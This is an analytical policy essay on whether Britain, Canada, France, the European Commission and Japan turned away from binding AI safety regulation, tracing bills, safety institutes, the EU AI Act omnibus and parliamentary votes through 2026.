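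Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan came out a week before Trump's inauguration. The government accepted almost all of its 50 recommendations, which included more computing infrastructure, better skills and wider use of AI. Clifford also supported the safety institute's testing. When Prime Minister Keir Starmer introduced the plan, he promised to "test AI long before we regulate", which is hard to reconcile with Labour's manifesto.

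Trump's return had not changed the official position by 3 February 2025, two weeks after he took office. That day Kyle, by now technology secretary, told Parliament that the government would "deliver on our manifesto commitment by placing binding requirements" on the leading developers. His statement, *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security of AI* (2025), adds that the law would build on the voluntary promises companies had made in Seoul and strengthen the institute's role.

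### Paris and the renamed institute

A week later Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security, the Law Gazette reported. The complaint is plausible, since the text left out catastrophic harm. On that reading, Britain refused because the statement was too weak on safety.

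Others suspected a simpler motive. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* (2025) that ministers might be "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". A year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which was no stronger on safety. That makes the official reason less convincing, but the refusal is still weak evidence for or against a turn away from safety.

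Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), lists its priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

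The legal scholar Rachovitsa rejects this account in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, arguing that Britain moved away from safety to match American priorities and that the institute now works only on security risks. The institute removed references to "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public materials. Britain and the United States also suggested renaming the international network of safety institutes, but the other members refused.

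Rachovitsa is right about bias and fairness, but the claim that only security risks remain is too strong. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The Bletchley Declaration expressed the same worry about loss of control. Rachovitsa also acknowledges that the British institute helped lead two joint testing exercises that the Americans skipped.

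The institute's remit on frontier AI stayed about as broad as before, but it narrowed on the subjects that Republicans associated with left-wing policy. Legislators in Idaho had similarly saved their bill by dropping the part about bias. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have wanted to align their messaging with American allies while keeping the institute's objectives. American influence may therefore have changed how ministers described the institute more than what it did.

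### The British bill that never came

Over the next year and a half, ministers' answers about the promised law became steadily vaguer:

- **End of 2024.** A draft bill should have been ready by now, according to an opinion piece, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). Nothing appeared.
- **April 2025.** The government "remain committed" to legislation but are still refining their proposals, a minister tells the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces the exchange).
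- **June 2025.** Kyle puts off a narrow bill that would have made companies submit their models to the institute for testing. He plans a "comprehensive" one for the next session, which would also deal with copyright, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* (2025).
- **July 2025.** The science minister, Patrick Vallance, says in a debate on Parallel Parliament that a consultation is in preparation and that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this".
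- **November 2025.** Another minister, Baroness Lloyd, cannot confirm the timing of any bill (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)).
- **May 2026.** The King's Speech contains no AI bill. It does contain a bill on regulating for growth, with powers to let businesses test new products under relaxed rules.

The June 2025 decision probably did the most damage. The narrow bill covered a few companies and one kind of duty. By adding copyright, Kyle tied it to a fight between the technology industry and musicians such as Elton John and Paul McCartney, who opposed letting developers train models on protected work unless its owners opted out. Any government would have found the larger bill slower to write and harder to pass.

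Vallance's answer in July also shows how ministers could defend delay without opposing safety. A peer had pointed out that Google released Gemini 2.5 without a safety card that companies had promised at Bletchley, and asked whether testing should be required by law. Vallance agreed that safety mattered and described the institute's voluntary work with companies. Ministers could more easily defend the lack of a law because they had a respected institute.

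Starmer left office in July 2026 with no AI bill before Parliament. In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on one yet under his successor, Andy Burnham.

### Canada's bill and the end of a parliament

Canada had gone further towards a law, and had started earlier. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in the same bill as a new privacy law for companies. AIDA would have required firms responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results. The drafters left most of the detail, including which systems counted as high-impact, to later regulations, and critics attacked them for it. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models too.

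On 6 January 2025, before Trump took office, Trudeau announced that he would resign. At his request, Parliament was also prorogued, or suspended, which ended the session and with it every government bill that had not passed. Trudeau was facing a revolt in his party that had nothing to do with AI policy.

This is a serious objection to counting Canada as a turn, since a bill that dies because a prime minister loses his party's support isn't evidence of the government's views on AI. But the objection doesn't explain why AIDA failed to return. Mark Carney became prime minister in March, called an election before Parliament met again, and won it in April. His government could have reintroduced the bill or written a better one.

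The prorogation ended AIDA, the proposed privacy law in the same bill, and a separate bill on online harms. In June 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) announced plans to revisit two of these subjects, with stronger protection of personal information and an online safety regime covering social media and chatbots. The laws it lists do not include general duties on AI developers like those in AIDA.

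AIDA had enough faults that ministers may have dropped the draft while still supporting its aim. By then, however, they had been in office for over a year.

### Solomon's change of emphasis

In May 2025 Carney appointed Canada's first minister for AI, the former broadcaster Evan Solomon, who also took charge of a regional economic development agency. In his first speech as minister, in June, Solomon said that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and make sure that its economy benefited from AI. The Liberals had earlier supported regulation, and they had won the only election held between then and the speech.

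Solomon promised a national strategy by the end of 2025, but the government missed that date. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *National AI strategy to be released next week, Carney says* that critics said Solomon's advisory group leaned too heavily on industry. Meanwhile, public debate had moved towards safety and social effects.

The strategy, AI for All, came out on 4 June 2026 and reflects both concerns. Carney's targets are mostly economic: C$200 billion of extra growth, 250,000 new jobs within five years, and a rise in AI adoption from about 12% to 60% by 2034. But *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) lists protecting Canadians and their democracy as the first of the strategy's six pillars. Solomon's department says trust "makes adoption possible", so the safety measures are partly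 meant to support growth.

Carney also promised C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to the Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy with plans for supercomputer* (2026). Trudeau's government had launched the institute in November 2024 with the same amount over five years, so its funding would roughly double if all the money is new. The C$50 million is a small part of the strategy, which includes at least C$2 billion of new investment.

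Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports that Conservatives and independent experts found the 50-page document "very short on details". The lack of detail makes the strategy better evidence of what the government wanted people to hear than of what it would do.

### How far each government turned

| | Britain under Starmer | Canada under Carney |
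|---|---|---|
| **Language** | Clear turn towards growth and opportunity | Clear turn in June 2025; more balanced by June 2026 |
| **Law** | Nothing repealed; promised frontier bill never introduced | AIDA died before Carney took office; no direct replacement in the 2026 strategy |
| **Institutions** | Institute kept and renamed; no work on bias, more on crime | Institute kept under its old name; larger role planned |
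| **Money** | Strong funding for the institute; far more for growth | C$50 million promised for the institute; far more for growth |

Both governments turned away from AI safety in their language, but not in their institutions or spending. In July 2025 Vallance put British spending on AI at up to £2 billion, including £500 million for domestic capabilities, but ministers didn't take this money from the institute. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's. The British institute had tested more than 30 models by June 2026.

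Legal changes are harder to compare, because Britain and Canada failed to make new rules, while Trump revoked an order that was already in force. Revoking an order takes a deliberate act, but a government can abandon a bill without announcing a decision, and ordinary caution may be enough to explain it. The British and Canadian cases therefore show that a centre-left government can let safety legislation lapse, but not that one would have revoked an existing order on its first day, as Trump did.

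Without the law, Britain's institute is also less secure. It is a unit inside a government department, and Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned in June 2026 that a future government could close it overnight. He wanted the law to make it an independent body (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Kyle's bill would at least have strengthened the institute's role.

### What ministers gave as their reasons

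British ministers said openly that they wanted AI to bring growth. On the day he renamed the institute, Kyle said in Munich that Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" and use AI to end "a decade of slow growth and stagnant productivity". He also warned that none of this was possible without reducing the risks (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, 2025).

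Labour had few other ways to pay for better services. It had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 and ruled out higher taxes on working people. Its own rules limited borrowing, which was becoming more expensive, and earlier governments had already made the easy savings. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, predicted that AI could save up to £40 billion a year. These constraints, which Ritchie and colleagues set out, match the growth mechanism almost exactly.

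Growth alone still doesn't explain the missing bill. Ritchie and colleagues argue that most of the economic gain will come from using AI, so well-designed rules for a handful of developers need not slow growth much. Investment is the most likely link between seeking growth and leaving developers alone. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment from overseas companies, especially American ones, that could easily put their money elsewhere. Britain's market is also small enough that a developer might leave it to avoid costly rules.

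Kyle came close to saying this himself. He described AI companies as "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and thought dealing with them called for humility and the statecraft Britain usually reserves for other countries. When he renamed the institute, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use its technology in public services, and said he wanted similar deals with other leading developers. His department was seeking help from the same companies its bill would have regulated. This is about as direct as evidence for Lindblom's structural power gets, though Kyle never gave it as his reason for delaying the bill.

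Neither impact assessments nor records of meetings between ministers and firms do much to settle the matter. British governments normally publish an impact assessment with a bill, but there was no bill, so ministers never had to put a figure on the investment they feared losing. Meetings are a poor guide to policy because their effect depends on what the companies asked for, which a list of meetings doesn't show. Access to industry pushed policy towards safety at least once, when the chief executives who met Sunak in May 2023 encouraged him to hold a safety summit.

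In the June 2026 debate, Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked why his party had replaced an important policy with a weaker one, and Lord Harper, a Conservative, later asked the same question. Baroness Lloyd replied that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors (Parallel Parliament).

She described the policy but did not explain why it had changed. AI had just as many uses when Labour wrote its manifesto, and the promise concerned a few developers. No sector regulator supervises their models as such. Earlier in the debate, Baroness Alexander, another Labour peer, had said more bluntly that the UK "fears impeding growth".

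That debate split the parties internally. Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer who opened it, wanted a general AI law, while Lord Young, also a Conservative, thought regulation would put Britain at a competitive disadvantage. Watson and Alexander wanted binding rules, but Lloyd, their own party's minister, defended having none. These are only a few peers who chose to speak, but their positions fit Chueri and Törnberg's finding that holding office makes politicians more favourable to AI. So does the record of Kyle, who attacked Sunak for refusing to regulate when in opposition, then put off his own bill once in office.

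Carney's reasons look similar, with more emphasis on national control of the technology. His office complained that Canada was among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale, and warned that this could drive talent and start-ups abroad and leave important technology in foreign hands. These concerns combine growth and competition for firms with a fear of foreign control, which would be a good reason to build Canadian AI but not to copy American policy.

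### Was it only a new government's reset?

AEI's evidence for a reset dates from Labour's first two months. Starmer's government cancelled £1.3 billion of planned AI investment, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It removed a co-founder of the safety institute from his job as a senior policy adviser, and cut its contribution to the institute's planned office in San Francisco. New governments often treat their predecessors' projects this way, and the early timing is consistent with that explanation.

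But most of the cancelled money was for computing power, which the Action Plan soon recommended expanding. The cancellation therefore looks more like an attempt to save money than a choice of growth over safety. Labour also kept Clifford on and retained much of the Conservatives' policy, including the institute and the reliance on existing regulators. Harper recognised the approach as the one his own government had set out.

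The AI bill is the bigger problem for this reading, because a government that starts afresh throws out the other party's plans, and this bill was Labour's own. A reset could explain the cuts of August 2024, but not why ministers spent the next two years retreating from their manifesto towards the position they had criticised in opposition. The left-right version does worse, because it predicted Labour's manifesto promise but not the policy Labour followed in office.

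In Canada the same party stayed in power, so the reset version predicts little change. Its defenders could extend it to new leaders, since Carney had just replaced Trudeau, but then it would no longer be an explanation about party. Besides, a new leader may make change easier without deciding its direction. Sunak kept Boris Johnson's "pro-innovation" approach when he first took over the Conservatives, and changed direction only after ChatGPT's release and the warnings that followed.

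### Washington's part

The British bill is the best evidence of American influence. Mediafax reported that ministers delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration, because they didn't want to discourage investment. Commentators also mentioned the hope of avoiding tariffs, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* (2025). No minister is on record giving either reason, but the timing suggests American influence, since Kyle reaffirmed the promise of a bill in early February 2025 and had postponed it by June.

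Trump can't have started the British turn, because Labour had softened its promise, commissioned the Action Plan and opened its office for speeding up approvals before the American election of November 2024. He may have helped to end a bill that was already losing support as the government gave priority to growth.

Canada seems to have turned away from AI safety no further than Britain did, and in some respects less far, even though it was the government most likely to give in to trade pressure, as it had over its digital services tax. It signed the Paris statement and kept "Safety" in its institute's name. Karadeglija noted that it had also strengthened ties with middle powers that favour regulation more than the United States does. By June 2026, Carney was planning online safety rules for chatbots, many of which come from American companies.

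## Did the turn begin before Trump's election? France and the European Commission

In Britain and Canada, a new leader may partly explain the new AI policy. France and the European Commission allow a cleaner comparison because their leaders stayed the same. Emmanuel Macron has been president of France since 2017, Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since 2019, and both promoted AI rules before they resisted or loosened them. If either changed position before November 2024, Trump's election can't have caused that change.

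### What France proposed in 2022

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would be "high-risk" and subject to strict duties. General-purpose systems fit this scheme badly, because their developers often don't know what customers will do with them. Slovenia, which chaired the talks between national governments in late 2021, drafted an article under which such systems would fall outside the Act until someone put them to a regulated use. France took the chair next and proposed deleting that article, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records.

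The French replacement, dated 13 May, is in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022). It covers general-purpose systems, including open-source ones, that "may be used as high risk AI systems". Their developers would have had to manage risks, check their data, keep technical documents for ten years, and share information with companies that built high-risk products on their systems.

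This was less sweeping than it sounds. Developers would have assessed their own compliance. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, and so was any developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had reason to expect misuse. The draft came six months before ChatGPT. Its examples of general-purpose functions include image recognition and translation, and it doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. France was extending product safety law to a new kind of product, and the draft barely addressed what we now call frontier AI.

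The country holding the Council presidency drafts compromises on behalf of all the governments, so the proposal may not have reflected France's own position. Kraus assumes it did, which may make the later reversal look larger than it was.

### The paper of November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, negotiators from the Parliament, the Commission and the national governments were settling the Act's final terms. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), they had made progress on a graduated system, with stricter duties for more powerful models, when France, Germany and Italy objected. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reported that officials from the Parliament walked out when the three governments pushed for a different approach.

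In mid-November the governments of Italy, France and Germany said in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) that they still supported an AI Act, but one that regulated "the application of AI and not the technology as such". For foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

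The mandatory part was a model card, which developers would publish for each model. It would describe the model's capabilities, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. Developers would face no penalties at first. If they kept breaking the transparency rules and failed to correct this, governments could introduce sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

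The paper came about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, where all three governments had signed the declaration. Biden had issued his AI order at the end of October, so Washington was moving towards AI safety while Paris was moving away from binding rules. Trump had not yet promised at his Iowa rally to cancel the order, so it is very unlikely that France was hedging against his return.

The three governments broke no promise, since the Bletchley Declaration did not commit anyone to passing a law. They named the G7's Hiroshima process as a model and proposed something like its voluntary code instead of legislation.

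Party doesn't explain much here either. At the time, France had a centrist president, Macron; Germany had a Social Democratic chancellor, Olaf Scholz; and Italy had a right-wing prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. Only Italy's government had clearly moved to the right since France's proposal of May 2022.

A Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) predicted that the agreement would speed up negotiations, while Taylor Wessing thought the U-turn could endanger the whole Act. France and its partners mostly lost, so France's change of position had much less effect on the law than on its own demands. The Commission offered a weaker text that kept the tiers, and the final Act has binding duties for general-purpose models. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Kroet, 2024).

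### Mistral and the former minister

Since May 2022, ChatGPT had appeared, and France had gained a company, Mistral, that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023.

Kraus notes that one of Mistral's co-founders was Cédric O, a founding member of Macron's party and formerly his secretary of state for digital affairs. O left the government in May 2022, the same month France circulated its proposal to regulate general-purpose AI. In 2023 he argued for lighter rules and warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. Taylor Wessing also attributes the U-turn to pressure from domestic AI companies. This account fits Italy less well than Germany, because Italy had no developer of similar standing to Germany's Aleph Alpha.

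A wish to protect Mistral from costs doesn't easily explain France's position. According to Brussels Signal, the binding rules in the Parliament's June 2023 plan would have covered only prominent providers, most of them American, which should have pleased a government that wanted to help a small French rival. The three governments objected that customers might then trust smaller European providers less. That is a reason to have the same rules for everyone, but it doesn't explain why the rules had to be weak. Perhaps French ministers expected Mistral to become a prominent provider before long.

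Bigger companies were lobbying too. CCIA Europe, a trade group for technology firms, led 15 associations in urging negotiators to regulate high-risk applications and "not ... the underlying technology as such". DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), which appears to be the same appeal, is dated 29 September. About seven weeks later, the three governments used almost the same words. Officials may have borrowed them from lobbyists, but the similarity isn't strong evidence of that, because the associations were themselves appealing to the Commission's original approach of regulating AI by use.

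Before Mistral existed, AFNUM, an alliance of French digital companies, had signed BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint response to the 2022 proposal. Lobbying alone therefore can't explain why the French government changed its mind when it did. Lobbyists could make a better case in 2023 because they could point to a French company that might lose.

Mistral had little of the structural power that Lindblom described, because a firm that had raised €105 million could not threaten the French economy by investing elsewhere. It did have access to ministers, and the French government was afraid of leaving the technology to the Americans, which is closer to the competition mechanism.

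By the Paris summit of February 2025, much more money was involved. On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France, about a thousand times what Mistral had raised in June 2023. The EU AI Champions Initiative followed the next day, with 70 European companies pledging to spend €150 billion, according to Torchio. These were pledges rather than spending, but a president collecting them on that scale has an obvious reason not to talk about new restrictions. Kraus points out that France had also begun planning the summit well before Trump's election.

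### The Commission under one president

Von der Leyen belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group in the European Parliament. Her Commission proposed the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. A month later Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that she had requested a year earlier.

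AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable*, a newsletter essay on AI regulation in the United States, the EU and Britain, traces the loosening of the AI Act to Draghi's report and an earlier one by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. Both reports argued that the burden of regulation was weakening Europe in the global technology race. National leaders then called for a "simplification revolution" at a meeting in Budapest on 8 November 2024. The meeting came three days after Trump's victory, which left very little time to devise an EU-wide programme in response, and Draghi had already made the same case in September.

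In February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Torchio immediately criticised the planned withdrawal, arguing that Europe should stand its ground. The new American administration may have made the directive seem not worth pursuing. But according to Kraus, France had questioned the directive well before the American election, so the proposal already had a powerful opponent.

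The Commission proposed amending the AI Act on 19 November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus. The package also includes changes to EU privacy and data law, which are still under negotiation. Lawmakers split off the AI part and hurried it through because most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It became law on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

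AI Central reports that by March 2026 the Commission had made ten simplification proposals in just over a year, and that the one on AI was the seventh. This fits a concern for growth, or general pressure from business, better than any cause specific to AI. The Commission was loosening rules on many subjects, so it would probably have got to the AI Act eventually.

### What the omnibus delayed and what it left alone

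The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is the omnibus itself, and from the original Act.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
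| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will have effects beyond 2028, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new start date can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. The later start date lets more systems qualify for this exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

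The omnibus permanently eases some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must only support them in learning about it. Fewer components count as safety components, and companies slightly above the "medium-sized" limit get some of the relief meant for smaller ones. Lawmakers also added bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people without their consent.

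Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. This is a reasonable argument, and White & Case says the extension doesn't materially reduce the work companies will have to do. But late standards don't explain the softer training duty or the relief for bigger firms.

The law on general-purpose models barely changed. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 must still comply by 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission lost the power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, but developers can still rely on a code that regulators consider adequate.

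The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines.

The EU loosened its law on AI in hiring, policing and medical devices while keeping its law on frontier AI. On frontier AI, the Commission's language moved away from safety much more than its rules did.

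### Before and after November 2024

| | France | European Commission and EU leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the American election** | Joint paper for self-regulation (November 2023); doubts about the Liability Directive; first plans for the Action Summit | Draghi report (September 2024) |
| **The same week** | | Budapest declaration |
| **After it** | Investments announced in Paris; Macron's promise to simplify European rules (February 2025) | Withdrawal of the Liability Directive (February 2025); omnibus proposed (November 2025) and in force (July 2026) |

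The 2023 paper shows that a turn against binding rules on frontier AI didn't require Trump's election. California's Democratic governor also vetoed a frontier AI bill before the election, in September 2024. The Draghi report shows only that the argument for loosening European rules didn't come from the new American administration.

But everything the EU actually withdrew or postponed is in the bottom row, and someone who attributes the turn to American influence could argue that Draghi's report would have been ignored if Harris had won. We can't tell from the dates whether this is right. Von der Leyen's second Commission took office in December 2024 and could hardly have acted much sooner. The delay in the standards also became more urgent as August 2026 approached, regardless of who was US president.

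### The move to the right in the European Parliament

Von der Leyen kept her job, but the European elections of June 2024 changed the parliament she depends on. The Greens and liberals lost seats, and parties to the right of the EPP gained seats. The Draghi report came out three months later. Party politics could therefore account for everything that happened in Brussels, although it can't account for the French paper.

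The seat numbers lend this some support. The EPP and the three groups to its right, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, hold 377 of the 718 occupied seats, going by the figures in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Together they could pass a law without votes from the centre or the left.

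They didn't pass this one. HowTheyVote.eu gives the final vote of 16 June 2026 by group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
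| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| **Total** | **423** | **57** | **174** |

The three groups on the right supplied only 33 of the 423 votes in favour, so the omnibus would still have passed by 390 to 51 without them. Most Socialists and Greens voted to delay the Act, although the left-right version of partisan theory predicts that they would defend it.

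They may not have liked voting for the delay, but the omnibus also included a ban on fake intimate images, which the Greens and the Left welcomed. If the omnibus had failed, the high-risk rules would have started in August without the standards that companies needed.

The right abstained because it thought the simplification did not go far enough. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reports that the ECR, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations all held this view, as did Renew, most of whose members voted for it anyway. The Patriots tried to have the agreement rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135. Left and right do differ on AI regulation, but they disagreed mainly about how far to loosen the Act, and the centre-left supported some loosening.

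A better version of the partisan reply is that the Socialists and Greens may have accepted a moderate omnibus to avoid a harsher one, because the EPP could have formed a majority with the right instead. The right had also been more cooperative earlier. In March the Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). The four groups from the Greens to the EPP have 450 members. Even if every member of the Left and every non-attached member voted in favour, at least 44 votes must have come from the right, assuming the groups were about the same size in March.

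If that bargaining power mattered, the final text should contain things that only the right wanted. The ECR's last amendments are a small test of this. Pisonero Hernàndez, in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, explains that the group wanted the Act to state that it doesn't apply to research, testing and development before release, and to tie the high-risk label to a genuine safety function. Parliament never voted on either amendment, because most members already backed the compromise. But the compromise narrows the definition of safety components, which partly meets the second demand. The threat of a right-wing majority may therefore have affected the details. It's much less likely to explain why the EU reopened the Act at all, since the national governments also had to agree and had settled their own position within weeks.

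Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 (78%) abstained, compared with 27% for the Parliament as a whole. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, found that the abstainers included most French members of Renew, Macron's group, and of the Socialists. The two groups probably had different reasons, but in this case a member's country was sometimes a better guide to their vote than their party.

### Lobbyists, Washington and the final text

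Attendance at the Commission's workshops shows that companies had plenty of access while it was preparing the omnibus. Their influence is better judged by comparing what they asked for with what they got. In November 2023 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) warned that bringing one AI product to market could cost a company with 50 employees well over €300,000. It made two requests that are easy to check: remove overlaps between the AI Act and existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, and limit the rules on foundation models to transparency.

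The omnibus largely meets the first request. The Commission can now stop applying parts of the Act where a product law already gives equal protection, and machinery is covered almost entirely by its own law. The second request failed in 2023 and again in 2026. The many companies that build or use AI products got relief, but the few that develop the largest models did not. Industry had been making both requests since Biden was president.

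The simplest version of the competition mechanism, in which governments loosen rules for fear that companies will relocate, doesn't explain this division well, because companies that sell in the EU can't escape the AI Act by moving abroad. A wish for growth explains it better. High-risk duties fall on thousands of European businesses that might otherwise adopt AI faster, while the duties on frontier models fall mostly on a handful of American companies.

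American influence explains the omnibus even less well. Apart from its wider trade demands, Washington's clearest complaint about European AI rules was the April 2025 letter about the code of practice for general-purpose models. If American pressure had shaped the omnibus, it would most likely have weakened the duties for those models. Instead, the omnibus kept those duties and gave their enforcer more powers.

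The Greens and the Left said in the June debate that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though Pisonero Hernández does not specify whose. The American mission had also objected to the Act as a whole, and American companies benefit from the delay to the high-risk rules as much as European ones do. The Commission may have offered Washington the concession it found easiest to make. But European businesses wanted the same concession, and Draghi had argued for lighter regulation before the American election, so the delay can be explained without American pressure.

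## Does the pattern depend on which countries are counted? Japan, South Korea and Australia

France and the European Commission are usually included in the comparison because they turned away from AI safety. Japan, South Korea, Australia and China can be chosen without that bias because all four signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, before the 2025 turn. Japan, South Korea and Australia are also rich democracies allied with the United States, and they faced much the same pressures as Britain and Canada.

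### Japan's plan for binding rules

During its G7 presidency in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima process, which was entirely voluntary for AI developers. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida then gathered 49 countries and regions into a "Friends Group" to support the process, and Japan launched an AI safety institute in February 2024, according to Japan Up Close (2024).

That month some people close to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which is conservative, proposed going much further. Four lawyers and a professor from a working group of the party's AI project team drafted the outline of a law, 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024), in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*. The government would designate the developers of foundation models above a certain size and give them seven duties:

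- test models for safety in high-risk areas, using outside testers as well as their own;
- share information about risks with the government and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- publish what each model can and cannot do;
- study the risks to society.

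Developers would report regularly to the government or a body such as the safety institute. Officials could inspect their premises after an incident, and companies that broke the rules would face fines or criminal penalties.

All seven duties came from voluntary promises that American companies had made to the Biden White House. The drafters' main argument was that the EU, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules, and Japan risked being the only one without them. If an American model caused trouble, they argued, its developer would answer first to the American and European regulators who could punish it, and the Japanese government would learn the details later. If a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offered a model in Japan, the government might know nothing about it.

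In May 2024 the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team, like the working group, recommended rules for large foundation models, according to *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The government had dropped the idea by the end of the year. On 26 December its AI Strategy Council adopted an expert panel's interim report, and Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba, ordered officials to prepare a bill (The Japan Times, 2024). The panel preferred existing laws and voluntary measures, and it rejected regulating only the largest models.

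CSIS attributes the change to the difficulty of assessing advanced models, Trump's repeal of Biden's order and the LDP's loss of its majority in October 2024. The repeal came more than three weeks after the council adopted the report, so it can't have caused the change, although officials already knew that Trump had won and what he had promised. Kishida had said on 1 August, three months before the American election, that any new law would be friendly to innovation and business. His statement doesn't rule out duties for a few large developers, but it suggests that enthusiasm for strict rules was already fading.

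Even so, American influence is more plausible here than in Britain. The February draft was based on the expectation that other countries would regulate, which is how a government reasons in the milder version of the regulation game. Once it was clear that the United States would not regulate, much of the draft's argument no longer applied.

### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Act sets up a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, to write a national AI plan (Japanese Law Translation, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, 2025). Companies that use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. The government must issue guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. The Act has no penalties, but The Japan Times reported that the government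 can publish the names of malicious businesses.

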